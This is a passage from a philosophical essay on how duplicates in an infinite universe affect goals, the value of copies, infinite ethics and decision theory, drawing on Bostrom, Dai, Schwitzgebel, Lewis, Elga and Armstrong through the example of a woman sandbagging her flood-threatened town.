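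In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the general problem of when agents keep their properties over time. They sketch some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its own situation. This removes the conflict in Dai's copying case, because under the plan made before the copying, the chooser gives the other copy two units.

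In its usual form, though, updateless decision theory gives the agent a fixed utility function over possible worlds. Before the agent learns where it is, it can't point to one of several duplicates, and no description distinguishes them, so its utility function can't favour one over the others. An agent that adopts this theory to avoid conflicts between its copies therefore also gives up any goal about one particular person or planet.

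## What duplicates are worth and whether they can be added up

If Ruth's goal widens to cover every Harwick, she still has to decide what each one is worth. If saving one town is worth 10 points, saving two that are exactly alike might be worth 20, or still only 10 because the second adds nothing new. With infinitely many towns, the points may not add up to a total she can use to compare her options.

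### One pain or two

Much of what matters about a flood is what people feel, so the first question is how to count identical experiences. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same state of pain produce two pains or one. He calls the first view "Duplication" and the second "Unification". The answer doesn't settle how many people there are, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share one.

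Bostrom argues that two brains in the same state have two experiences. Under Unification, the view that they have only one, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world. Neither would torturing someone, if a brain elsewhere was already in the state that the torture produced. He finds both consequences very hard to believe. In an infinite universe, every possible state of a human brain almost certainly exists somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification were also true, nobody could ever cause a pain or a pleasure, and Ruth's sandbags would spare nobody any distress.

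Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Astronomers find that the cosmic background radiation is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some astronomers with faulty instruments get 3.1 instead. We would normally say such errors are rare, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence that the true value is about 2.7. But if identical experiences count only once, each specific kind of experience occurs exactly once, so mistaken readings are about as common as correct ones.

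These arguments make Unification implausible, but Duplication helps a wide goal less than one might hope. If Ruth steps on a nail, her pain is a new one, but it doesn't increase the number of pains, because infinitely many plus one is still infinitely many.

Arnold Zuboff defends the other side in *One Self* (1990). He imagines your brain and an exact duplicate lying at opposite ends of an operating table, with electrodes feeding both the same signals. A scientist instantly swaps a quarter of your brain with the matching quarter of the duplicate. You would presumably stay at your end of the table. The same seems true after each further swap, until all of your brain's original matter is at the far end. Yet if the scientist had carried each brain whole to the opposite end, you would have gone with yours. The two procedures have the same result, and Zuboff doubts that a difference in history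 could decide which end you are at. He concludes that there was only ever one subject, with one experience, at both ends. He suggests that an experience is like a novel. A shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has two books but only one novel, and swapping half the pages between the books doesn't affect the novel.

Bostrom replies that two streams of experience continue throughout the exchange, one at each end. This seems right, because there is a working brain at each end at every stage. We can therefore count two streams even though the exchange makes it hard to say which person is where. A pain also seems more like a reading of a novel than like the novel itself, and two people who read the same page in different rooms do two readings.

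Zuboff has a statistical argument too. Your existence took incredible luck if only one particular collection of matter could have been you, but much less if any brain with the right pattern would have been you. He compares this to finding a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up, which is strong evidence that they are double-headed. But you could have found some tails, whereas you could never have found that you didn't exist. Zuboff also uses this reasoning to conclude that all conscious beings are a single person, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has a reason to distrust the reasoning.

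If there can be two experiences, we need to know when a second one begins. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind. Someone divides every wire lengthwise, slides a sheet of insulation between the halves, and then pulls them apart to make two computers. He thinks the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could respond to a different input. Because the insulation could cover only some of the parts or let some signals through, he accepts that the number of identical experiences can be a fraction.

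*The Ethics of Copying Conscious States and the Many Worlds* describes an opposing view, on which the number of physical copies isn't well defined and so can't matter. According to the post, this view is hard to combine with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, because it undermines some of the most appealing ways to derive quantum probabilities there. The problem of counting copies is less serious for Harwicks, because the towns are too far apart to share any parts, so any finite region contains a definite number of them.

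### A hundred copies of one world

Even if there are two experiences, the second might be worth less than the first. Wei Dai (2009), in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, tests this with a choice. A hundred computers are running identical simulations of our world, none of which affects any other, and you live in one of them. The organisation that runs them is almost out of money and lets you choose between two options:

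- A: It shuts down 99 of the simulations and keeps one running for certain.
- B: It takes a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and a 99% chance of losing them all.

On average, one simulation survives either way, so a utilitarian who gives every copy full value would be indifferent. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would too. He thinks extra identical copies add little as long as one survives.

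Let $v(n)$ be the value of having $n$ copies, with $v(0)=0$. Then A is better if

$$v(1) > 0.01\,v(100), \quad\text{or}\quad v(100) < 100\,v(1).$$

So you can prefer A and still value the other 99 copies, as long as you think a hundred copies are worth even slightly less than a hundred times as much as one.

Readers of the post suggested other reasons for choosing A, including caution. Many people prefer a sure gain to a small chance of a gain a hundred times as large. But another reader pointed out that people are cautious with money because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Justifying the same caution with copies would require explaining why each extra copy is worth less, which was Dai's question.

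Another suggestion was self-interest, but if the organisation picks the survivor at random, your own simulation has a 1% chance of surviving under either option. The chance that *some* copy survives is 100% under A and 1% under B, so self-interest favours A only if you would live on in any surviving copy, as Zuboff believes. One reader preferred B because A guarantees 99 deaths, while B is a risk that everyone takes together.

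The most useful reply supposes that somebody else will keep a further fifty copies running whatever you do. Its writer then finds it more reasonable to be indifferent between A and B, but still thinks both are better than switching off all hundred simulations and spending the money on a good time. These judgements fit together if the value of the copies has two parts:

$$v(n) = a + bn \quad (n \geq 1).$$

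Here $a$ is the value of at least one such world existing, and $b$ is the value of each copy. In Dai's original case, A is worth $a+b$ and B is worth $0.01(a+100b) = 0.01a + b$, so A is better by $0.99a$. With the extra fifty copies, A and B are both worth $a+51b$, while switching off the hundred leaves $a+50b$.

An infinite universe always contains further copies, so $a$ is always safe and only $b$ is at stake. Someone who prefers A for the sake of $a$ should therefore stop preferring it once they learn about the duplicates. One participant in the discussion says the intuition behind A applies only to copies relatively near each other. But it is hard to see why distance should matter, since nearby simulations that don't affect each other are as separate as distant ones.

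Another reader tests whether $b$ can be large. A cinema offers to show an AI a film worth 100 units of happiness for a price of 10. For 1,000, it will make ten thousand copies of the AI, show them all the same film, and merge them back into one. If the copies' pleasures add up, the second offer is worth a million units, but the reader thinks a sane AI would turn it down. If the cinema threatened to torture the copies instead, it would be much harder to believe that torturing ten thousand is no worse than torturing one. Some people do believe this, including a reader who regards fifty synchronised copies as one individual in fifty places. Those of us who don't should probably conclude that identical experiences do add up, and that the second offer seems poor because the merged AI would remember only one film.

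One reader suggests valuing a slightly different copy of a person by how much information it takes to describe the differences. This would make ordinary people worth less than eccentrics, so the reader adds a threshold beyond which everybody counts fully. A copy a fifth of the way to the threshold would count as a fifth of a person. But in an infinite universe everyone already has exact duplicates elsewhere, so under this rule no one would add any value, which is as hard to believe as Unification.

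Dai offered no solution in 2009, and he still seems to regard the matter as open. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists utilitarianism among the problems he has tried to make clearer to other people, and links to the 2009 post. When a reader of the LessWrong version asked who outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's circle had made progress on these problems, Dai replied that not much came to mind.

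### Whether repetition adds value

Schwitzgebel asks a similar question about repetition in time. Suppose that a universe begins, runs its course and ends, and that this is worth $x$. It might then happen again in exactly the same way, once or endlessly. He describes four views of what the repetitions are worth, and each implies an answer to Dai's choice if we treat copies in space in the same way:

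| View | Two runs | Endless runs | Dai's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | $x$ | $x$ | A |
| Linear value | $2x$ | Infinite | Either |
| Diminishing returns | Between $x$ and $2x$ | Finite or infinite | A |
| Loss of value | Less than $x$ | Worse still, perhaps infinitely bad | A |

Schwitzgebel argues against equal value and loss of value with a story about a goldfish. It swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, and each circuit is exactly like the one before. It remembers only the last thirty seconds, so it enjoys the same reeds and passing fish as if for the first time. If you stopped the fish and explained this, it would still want to go on, and you would harm it by preventing that. He concludes that repeating a good experience adds value, however often it has happened before.

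The story shows that an experience can be worth having again. But you would be stopping a particular fish that wants to continue, which could explain the harm without a general rule about repetition. A closer comparison with the Harwicks would be an identical pool that nobody has filled yet. If you never fill it, no fish is disappointed, and it is less obvious that anything has gone wrong.

The case for counting repeats separately is stronger for pain. If the goldfish scraped itself on the same stone in every circuit, the tenth scrape would be as bad as the first. If an identical pool had an identical stone, you would have good reason to remove both stones. This is Bostrom's point about copied brains again, and it doesn't depend on a wish to continue.

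Equal value also creates a problem in an infinite universe. If every good thing already exists somewhere and a second copy adds no value, a wide goal gives nobody a reason to do anything.

Some goods may still lose value through repetition. Schwitzgebel notes that the *Mona Lisa* would presumably be worth less if there were a billion of them, though he suspects that this reflects how we price scarce things. He grants that the first run may be special and concludes that later runs add less value. If the value of each further run doesn't shrink towards zero, endless repetition is still infinitely valuable. A simple version of this view is the formula $a+bn$, where $a$ is counted once and $b$ is counted for each of $n$ runs. Most of a painting's value may belong in $a$, but the value of relieving a pain belongs in $b$ because it counts each time.

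### When the total is already infinite

Suppose Ruth wants as many Harwicks as possible to stay dry. Infinitely many will stay dry whatever she does, so keeping one more dry doesn't increase the number. Knobe and colleagues make the same point about the donor who wants more goldfinches, and about anyone who thinks morality means increasing the total happiness in the universe.

Schwitzgebel compares giving money to a good charity with burning the money to set fire to a neighbour's house. Let the short-term values of these acts be $m$ and $n$. If there is infinite good elsewhere, both totals are infinite:

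$$m + \infty = n + \infty.$$

If there is also infinite bad, neither total is defined. Doubting that the universe is infinite doesn't help much. Even if you give it only a 0.01% chance, the expected value is $0.9999m + 0.0001\times\infty$, which is still infinite, where $m$ is the value if the universe is finite.

One way out is to look only at the difference an act makes. Knobe and colleagues credit Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan with a modification of this kind. It implies that you do the right thing if you increase the total happiness of some finite set of people and affect nobody else. In Ruth's case, saving her town is worth 10 points more than letting it flood, and the difference everywhere else is zero, so the sum is

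$$10 + 0 + 0 + 0 + \cdots = 10.$$

This gives the sensible answer, but it requires keeping track of which town is which. Imagine an endless row of towns, alike except that those to the left of a certain point are dry and those to the right are flooded. If you save the first flooded town, the boundary moves one place, and the new row has the same pattern as the old one. Comparing the rows town by town shows an improvement, but both rows would satisfy a goal that depended only on the pattern equally well.

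The method also gives no clear answer if an act affects infinitely many people, and Schwitzgebel argues that almost every act does. If Ruth raises her hand, she deflects air molecules and light. Some of the light escapes into space and changes what it hits, and in an endless future the effects never stop. The differences between two acts might run $10 + 1 - 1 + 1 - 1 + \cdots$, which never converges. Schwitzgebel notes that a more refined method by Hayden Wilkinson doesn't help in a similar case, because the difference is plus or minus infinity with equal probability.

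Ruth could instead work out the *expected* difference at each place and time before adding anything up. She has no idea whether her distant effects will be good or bad, so each of those expected differences is zero, and the sum is 10 again. Schwitzgebel rejects a similar shortcut because ordinary rules of subtraction lead to absurdities with infinite series, but this series is just $10+0+0+\cdots$, which doesn't have this problem. However, Ruth can then say only that her choice is better at every place where she can predict its effects, not that it will make the whole universe better.

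Another repair uses densities instead of totals. Knobe and colleagues define how common something is by its frequency inside a growing sphere, and one could rank outcomes by the share of Harwicks that stay dry. A universe where 60% stay dry would then be better than one where 40% do, even though both contain infinitely many dry towns. But saving one town raises the share by only one in a million in a sphere with a million Harwicks, and the increase shrinks to zero as the sphere grows. A goal about densities therefore gives Schwitzgebel's donor no reason to prefer charity to arson, and it gives Ruth no reason to fill a sandbag unless her choice is somehow linked to the choices of a fixed share of the other Ruths.

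It is also possible to count some copies for less than others. Suppose the shortest description of a town's location takes $L$ binary digits, and give that town a weight of

$$w = 2^{-L}.$$

The weights add up to at most one if no complete description is the beginning of a longer one. If there is also a limit to how good or bad a single town can be, the weighted total is finite, and saving any town increases it.

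This approach has the same drawbacks as Kosoy's weights. Suffering matters less in a town that is harder to locate, and infinite space has no natural starting point for the descriptions. Ruth could start from "here", but the result would depend on which descriptions she allowed. A typical distance as large as Tegmark's estimate for the nearest copy of a person takes more than $3 \times 10^{29}$ binary digits to write in metres. If she could use only distances, even her nearest duplicate would count for almost nothing, and her goal would be local in practice. But "the nearest other person exactly like me" is a short description of that duplicate and would give her a substantial weight. Dai's 2025 list includes UDASSA, a theory that weights observers by description length, among the ideas that have problems.

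Schwitzgebel would rather stop evaluating acts by their total consequences. He recommends discounting distant effects or ignoring them beyond some range, though he doesn't expect any such rule to be elegant. Knobe and colleagues likewise ask whether it might be enough to increase the happiness "around here". For Ruth, this would turn a wide goal back into a local one, since any range short enough to be practical contains only one Harwick.

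### Uniqueness and the end of a civilisation

Some people value things for being the only ones of their kind. Knobe and colleagues give the examples of a collector with a unique painting, a scientist who is proud to be the only person to have had a certain insight, and an environmentalist protecting the last herd of a species. If duplicates exist, all three are wrong to believe that what they value is unique.

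People can keep most of these concerns after the discovery. The scientist can still be proud of having worked something out without copying it from anyone. The environmentalist can still want wild herds on this planet, where people and other animals live with them. Only someone who wanted the whole universe to contain exactly one such painting has lost what they valued.

The same distinction matters for the end of our own civilisation. Knobe and colleagues say that the survival of duplicate civilisations should reassure people only to the extent that they feared the universe would no longer contain anything like humanity. They think our actual concern mixes beliefs, desires and emotions, and that learning of the duplicates should affect some of these. They leave open how much difference it makes overall.

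In the formula, duplicates secure $a$, the value of there being any civilisation like ours. They don't reduce $b$, which includes the suffering of everyone who would die and the good lives that people here might otherwise have had. They also don't reduce anyone's local concern for their own children. So duplicates make our extinction less bad in one respect, by an amount that depends on the size of $a$.

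They also do so only if they exist. Someone who is 90% confident in the cosmology should think there is a 10% chance that $a$ depends on us. If $a$ is very large, that 10% chance may be reason enough to be almost as careful as before.

### Lewis and the charge of indifference

Philosophers were arguing about a similar threat before it came up in inflationary cosmology. Modal realism is the view that every possible world exists and is as real as ours, although nothing in one world can affect another. Robert Adams asked in 1974 what is wrong with bringing about evils if they will happen in some other world anyway. David Lewis, the best-known defender of modal realism, answers this question in a section of *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) called "A Road to Indifference?"

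*Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation* (Baltimore 2011) quotes the main part of Lewis's reply. If you bring about evils, you are a causal source of evil, which a virtuous person doesn't want to be. Of the evils in other worlds, Lewis says, "They aren't your evils." He adds that our moral aims are egocentric. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains that egocentric aims, in his sense, include concern for one's family, country or planet, so they needn't be selfish. Lewis accepts that a utilitarian who wants to maximise the total good wherever it occurs has a problem, because the total across all possible worlds can't change.

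This reply works for Ruth as long as her goal is local, and the father comforting his daughter could say much the same. It works less well for someone with a wide goal. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, compares it to the claim that we are responsible only for our own poor, a moral position that people can reject.

Lewis also suggests that an ethics of our own world is universal enough. Such an ethics excludes people in other possible worlds but not Ruth's duplicates, who live in her universe. To exclude the duplicates, he would need his further claim that even an ethics of our own world betrays our particular affections.

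In another respect, a wide goal makes more sense for duplicates than for possible worlds. The contents of an infinite universe could have been different, whereas Lewis holds that the whole system of possible worlds could not, so it is futile to want it to be. Knobe and colleagues point out that someone who accepts their cosmology can still say that the universe would be better if you did one thing rather than another, though not because the total would be larger.

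The threat of indifference is most serious if someone else is bound to do the opposite of what you do. Cresswell describes a case from Mark Heller in which Roz can save a drowning child on Earth and Lisa can save one on another planet. A pair of linked electrons in their brains guarantees that exactly one of them will choose to act. Heller thinks that Roz may have no clear duty to save the child in front of her, because one child will be saved and one will drown whatever she does. Hill (2022) replies to the version about possible worlds in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*. He argues that your act does make a difference if decisions should be based on what you cause, as Lewis believed.

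No such link connects the Harwicks. Infinitely many Ruths will pull a child out of the river tonight and infinitely many will fail to, but this Ruth's success doesn't cause any of the others to fail.

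## When the local goal and the wide goal recommend different acts

Ruth's success doesn't cause any of the other Ruths to succeed either. Her sandbags protect one town, and each of the others protects her own. Under these conditions, it often makes no practical difference whether her goal is local or wide. Suppose an act $a$ is worth $u(a)$ to the town where someone performs it and nothing to any other town. If $N$ duplicates all perform it, the mean over their towns is

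$$\frac{u(a)+u(a)+\cdots+u(a)}{N} = u(a),$$

which is exactly what the act is worth to Ruth's town alone. A Ruth who wants her own Harwick to stay dry and a Ruth who wants Harwicks to be dry on average will therefore rank all their options in the same order. You could watch either of them all week without finding out which goal she had.

If the number of towns is finite, the two goals recommend the same act even when the duplicates act differently. With forty Harwicks, a Ruth who makes her own town better off by 10 points raises the mean by a quarter of a point, whatever the other 39 do. That change is small, but it still ranks her options in the same order as the effect on her own town does. With infinitely many Harwicks, the change in the mean is zero, and the two goals can recommend different acts.

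### One planet's chance of survival

Suppose someone on this planet can perform an act that raises its chance of surviving the century from 0.5 to 0.9. Infinitely many duplicate planets face the same danger, and the outcome on each is independent of the others. What the act gains depends on the agent's goal. It may also depend on whether we change only this agent's choice or assume that all her duplicates choose as she does:

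| Goal | Gain if only this agent's choice counts | Gain if all duplicates choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| This planet survives | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The share of duplicates that survive | 0 | 0.4 |
| At least one duplicate survives | 0 | 0 |
| The number that survive | None (infinite either way) | None (infinite either way) |

Half the planets survive if nobody performs the act, and 90% survive if everybody does. Both shares are practically certain, because good and bad luck even out over so many planets. But saving or losing one planet doesn't change the share. Bostrom (2011) similarly argues in *Infinite Ethics* that one person in an infinite world can change neither the average happiness nor the total.

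Some of these results don't depend on infinity. With only forty planets, the chance that all of them die if nobody acts is about one in a trillion, so an agent who wants at least one to survive has almost nothing to gain by acting. But an agent who cares about the number of survivors adds 0.4 of a planet on average by acting alone, and if all forty agents act, they add 16 on average.

Only the local goal gives the agent the same reason to act in both columns. If she cares about the share of planets that survive, she first has to decide whether she may count her duplicates' choices along with her own. Bostrom considers treating all the copies of a person as a single scattered agent, which he calls "YOU". This combined agent can change the share, even though no single copy can.

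### The novelist's evening

Knobe and colleagues imagine a novelist who is deciding whether to work on his book or watch a sitcom. He accepts their cosmology, so he believes that infinitely many people exactly like him face the same decision. Whether he should take them into account depends on what makes a choice rational. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, give rough definitions of the two main theories. According to causal decision theory, you should do what is likely to cause a good outcome. According to evidential decision theory, you should do what gives you strong evidence that a good outcome will occur. Both theories score an act $a$ by multiplying the value $V(o)$ of each outcome $o$ by a probability and adding up the results, but they use different probabilities:

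$$\text{causal: } \sum_o V(o)\,P(a \text{ causes } o), \qquad \text{evidential: } \sum_o V(o)\,P(o \mid a).$$

Suppose the novelist wants the largest possible share of these novels to be finished. His working tonight won't cause anyone else to work, but it is evidence that others are working, because they are exactly like him. Knobe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that by working he would maximise the expected frequency with which his counterparts work. They then assume, without argument, that he should follow some version of causal decision theory and so shouldn't aim to do this.

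If he wants only to finish his own novel, he doesn't have to choose between the theories. The others' actions don't affect his book, so evidence about them is irrelevant to his goal.

The evidence is weaker than "all duplicates choose alike" suggests. Whatever he decides, infinitely many of his duplicates will decide the opposite, because each option has some chance of happening. What the duplicates share is that chance. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that 90% of people in his exact state will work tonight and that only 10% will. If he works, the 90% figure becomes nine times as likely as the other, so the share he should expect is

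$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

If he watches television, it is 0.18. If the agent who can protect her planet were equally uncertain about her duplicates, her evidential gain would be $0.4 \times (0.82-0.18)$, or about 0.26, instead of 0.4.

If he already knew that exactly 90% of people in his state would work, he would learn nothing new about them from his own choice, so the gain in the share would be zero on the evidential theory too. The evidential argument therefore works only for agents who don't fully know their own dispositions, though that includes every human being.

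### The same evening in every cycle

In a universe that recurs exactly, every cycle repeats the novelist's choice, and nobody exactly like him chooses differently. Knobe and colleagues think this would give his decision enormous significance, which Nietzsche called "the greatest weight". In their own cosmology, the options he rejects also happen infinitely often, so they conclude that it doesn't give his decision that significance.

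Even under exact recurrence, the extra weight needn't change what he should do. If an evening's work is worth $b$ to him and costs him $c$, then $n$ repetitions are worth

$$n(b-c),$$

which is positive exactly when $b$ is greater than $c$. Repetition multiplies the costs as well as the benefits. He can therefore decide by thinking about tonight, whether or not he counts the other cycles.

*On infinite ethics* describes someone choosing between a \$5,000 donation that will save a life and a family holiday. In an infinite universe, an evidential decision theorist treats the donation as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many holidays. The essay raises the question of whether one infinity outweighs the other. If we compare lives and holidays per donor, the question is again whether one life is worth more than one holiday.

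Duplicates can change the answer if part of the donor's goal is local and part is wide. Suppose she cares about saving lives everywhere, but cares about her own family's holiday and not those of her duplicates. If she follows evidential decision theory, she multiplies the lives saved by the number of people who choose as she does, but counts the holiday only once. With enough duplicates, the local part of her goal will hardly ever affect what she does.

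MacAskill and colleagues argue that even people who doubt the evidential theory should often follow it. In their example, one box contains a dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A second box contains ten doses if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The causal theory favours taking both boxes, because this causes you to have one more dose than taking only the second would. But taking only the second is good evidence that you will find ten doses in it, so the evidential theory favours that.

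If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box saves 8.8 more lives in expectation than taking both on the evidential theory, while taking both saves one more life on the causal theory. Someone who gives the evidential theory only a 1% chance of being correct would normally take both. But suppose 1,025 other people face the same boxes, and each is one percentage point more likely to take one box if you do. The evidential advantage, weighted by 1%, then equals the causal advantage weighted by 99%. An infinite universe contains far more than 1,025 such people.

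This argument assumes that it is rational to hedge between theories of rationality, which is controversial. It also assumes that more people choose as you do than choose the opposite, and it applies only to altruists with a wide enough goal. Someone who wants the cure only for her own town gains nothing from doses in other towns, so her stakes stay at 8.8 to 1 however many duplicates she has.

If hedging is rational, it also gives an agent who cares about the share of planets that survive a reason to save her own. Suppose she is 99% sure of the causal theory. On that theory nothing she does affects the share, so she loses nothing by following the evidential theory, on which saving her planet is worthwhile. She and her neighbour with a purely local goal will then both act to save their planet, though for different reasons.

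### One unit for me or two for my copy

If the copies can affect one another, causal and evidential decision theory may disagree even about a local goal. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason in exactly the same way. Each twin does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Causal theorists defect and get \$1,000 each, while evidential theorists cooperate and get \$1,000,000 each. Agents who follow functional decision theory also cooperate, because they ask what would happen if the reasoning they share with their twin led to one choice or the other.

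Wei Dai's choice between one unit of pleasure for yourself and two for your copy has similar consequences, but they depend on how many of the copies get to choose. In the original version only one does. If both have the same choice, keeping gives each of them one unit and giving gives each of them two:

| Goal and theory | Only one copy chooses | Both copies choose |
|---|---|---|
| Own pleasure, causal theory | Keep one | Keep one |
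| Own pleasure, evidential theory | Keep one | Give two |
| Total pleasure of both, either theory | Give two | Give two |

When only one copy chooses, the local and wide goals recommend different acts under both evidential and causal decision theory. When both choose, a selfish evidential theorist acts like an altruist, because giving up one unit is evidence that her copy will do the same and she will receive two. A selfish causal theorist sees no reason to give up the unit, because doing so would not cause her copy to give.

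This conflict can't arise between Ruth and the women in distant Harwicks, because they are out of her reach. If her goal is to keep her own town dry, she should fill the sandbags under either theory.

### Not knowing which duplicate you are

Ruth can always call her town "this one", and usually that is all she needs to know to protect it. But if duplicates face different dangers and can't tell which danger is theirs, an agent may need to know which duplicate she is. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a villain who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force tells him in a message that it has made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the battlestation. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes.

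Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and that he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. Elga's principle is that if two situations exist in the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside, you should consider it equally likely that you are in either. This doesn't imply that you are probably a brain in a vat, because you would first need a reason to believe that such brains exist.

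Elga supports the principle with a story about a man called Al, whom scientists copy while he sleeps. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on the copying. Al and the duplicate wake up feeling exactly the same. Let $A_H$ be Al's degree of belief that he is Al and the coin landed heads, $A_T$ that he is Al and it landed tails, and $D_T$ that he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Learning that he is Al shouldn't change his view of the coin, so

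$$\frac{A_H}{A_H + A_T} = 0.1.$$

Elga then claims that his view of the coin also shouldn't change if he learns "either I am Al and it landed heads, or I am the duplicate and it landed tails". In that case

$$\frac{A_H}{A_H + D_T} = 0.1,$$

and therefore $A_T = D_T$. If the coin landed tails, he is equally likely to be either man. Since he also thinks that heads has a 10% chance overall, the same follows if it landed heads.

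To defend the second equation, Elga changes the story so that only Al wakes up after heads and only the duplicate wakes up after tails. Someone wakes with the same experiences either way, so waking up seems to be no evidence about the coin.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue that this step is circular, because Al can keep his view of the coin unchanged only if he has already assumed that he is equally likely to be either man. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares the reasoning to a famous mistake about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant sees no reason to switch to the remaining door, although switching would double the chance of winning. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's confuse risk with uncertainty, because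 having no idea of the odds is different from knowing that they are even.

Dr. Evil may have to surrender even if the critics are right to dispute the figure of 50%. If torture would be nine times as bad for him as giving up his plans, he should surrender as long as he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that he is the duplicate, and he would need a good reason to put the chance below that.

Whether the threat works also depends on what he wants. If he cares only about destroying the Earth, he should ignore the message, because surrendering would stop the bomb if he is Dr. Evil and achieve nothing if he is the duplicate. He should also refuse if he cares only about the welfare of the man who built the battlestation, since that man isn't in danger of torture. The threat works on him if he cares about *himself*, whoever he turns out to be. Until he read the message, "me" and "Dr. Evil" seemed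 to refer to the same man, so he may never have considered which of them he cared about.

An infinite universe doesn't weaken the threat. Infinitely many Dr. Evils receive the message, but if there is one duplicate for each of them, half of its readers are duplicates. Making more copies would change the ratio. Elga points out that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences matching his own, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The Force could reply with thousands of brains, and he with millions. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that Earth's fate could depend on this "brain race".

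### Selfish and selfless copies

Armstrong's approach in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) avoids the question of how likely an agent is to be each copy. The paper's example is a version of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person created can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should they be willing to pay?

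Suppose the price is $x$ pounds. After heads, one person loses $x$. After tails, two people each gain $1-x$. If they care about their total wealth, the expected gain from buying is

$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12 \cdot 2(1-x) = 1 - \tfrac32 x,$$

so they should pay up to two thirds of a pound. If they care about average wealth, tails counts only once. The expected gain is then $\tfrac12 - x$, and they should pay no more than 50 pence.

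Selfish copies can have either limit, depending on what they mean by "myself". Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that after heads the machine is equally likely to create either one. If Beauty cares about one particular body, she has nothing to lose when only Snow White exists. Her expected gain is

$$\tfrac14(-x) + \tfrac14(0) + \tfrac12(1-x) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac34 x,$$

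which again gives a limit of two thirds. But she may think that anyone with her exact psychology who exists alone would be her. In that case she also counts the loss when only Snow White exists, and her limit is 50 pence. This second kind of selfish agent gets the same score as the averaging altruist in every possible outcome, so no bet of this kind could distinguish them.

Armstrong assumes in his calculations that the copies decide together. He calls a belief about how two agents' decisions are related a linking, and a linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For identical agents, "we will choose the same" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" isn't, because they will still choose the same even if both believe it. In anthropic decision theory, an agent accepts self-confirming linkings with any other agent that would also accept them, and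 then picks the best option given those linkings.

When both copies face the choice between one unit and two, selfish agents of this kind will therefore both give. If they care about the share of planets that survive, they will count the full 0.4. Some duplicates may still act differently, because Armstrong allows identical agents to choose at random if they use the same probabilities.

A causal theorist can object that the copies still don't cause each other's decisions. Armstrong replies that his theory is practical and that he doesn't claim it is the ideal theory of rationality. Anyone who knew they were about to be copied, and who cared about all the copies, would want them to cooperate. For selfish copies, he suggests treating cooperation as a deal that each would like everyone to follow. This is a good reason to build agents that cooperate, but a selfish copy who could break the deal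 without affecting her twin's decision would still gain by doing so. In infinite universes, the theory still gives answers if there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be, or if the agents have only finitely many options, whereas the usual methods for assigning a probability to being each copy break down.

### Separate luck and shared luck

The two goals can recommend different acts when the outcome is uncertain, even if every duplicate acts alike. Suppose Harwick has 1,000 houses. Raising the old wall will certainly save 400 of them, while a new barrier has an equal chance of saving all of them or none. Many people who care only about their own town would choose the wall, because losing everything is so much worse than losing 600 houses. If we represent this caution by scoring each outcome as the square root of the number of houses saved, the wall scores 20 and the barrier scores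 15.8 on average.

Consider someone who cares about the average number of houses that survive per town across all the Harwicks. If every town builds the barrier and their outcomes are independent, that average is almost certain to be 500. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so the barrier is better than the wall. Her caution is no reason to avoid the barrier, because so many independent gambles even out. For the same reason, an insurance company can accept risks that would ruin a single householder.

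But if she calculates each town's cautious score first and then averages the scores, the wall still scores higher, 20 to 15.8, as it does for the local goal. So someone who widens a goal from one town to all of them has to decide whether the wide goal should be cautious about each town or only about the overall result.

The reason the barrier has a 50% chance of working also matters. If chance events during the storm decide the outcome, some barriers will hold and others will fail. If the uncertainty instead comes from a possible mistake in the plans, nearly all the barriers will hold or nearly all will fail, because exact duplicates have the same plans. Caring about every Harwick then no longer removes the risk. The same is true of Dai's choice about the hundred simulations, where a single gamble decides what happens to every copy.

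### Effects that never end

In all these cases of distant duplicates, an act affects only its own surroundings, unless its effects spread from one particle to the next forever, as Schwitzgebel argues they do when you raise a hand. Schwitzgebel and Barandes add in *The Weirdness of the World* that, if effects do spread this way, your act will eventually have almost every kind of effect that it has a fixed chance of having.

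In one example, you raise your hand, which causes a particle to reach a radio telescope on a planet that formed long after our stars burned out. The particle triggers an alert, and an astronomer investigates it instead of sending an email. As a result, she postpones a hiking trip on which she would have fallen to her death. Raising your hand therefore saves her life, but it also causes someone else's death.

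The argument has four assumptions:

- The universe is infinite.
- It continues forever after the stars have died.
- Galaxies like ours keep forming by chance, and the rate at which they form doesn't keep falling.
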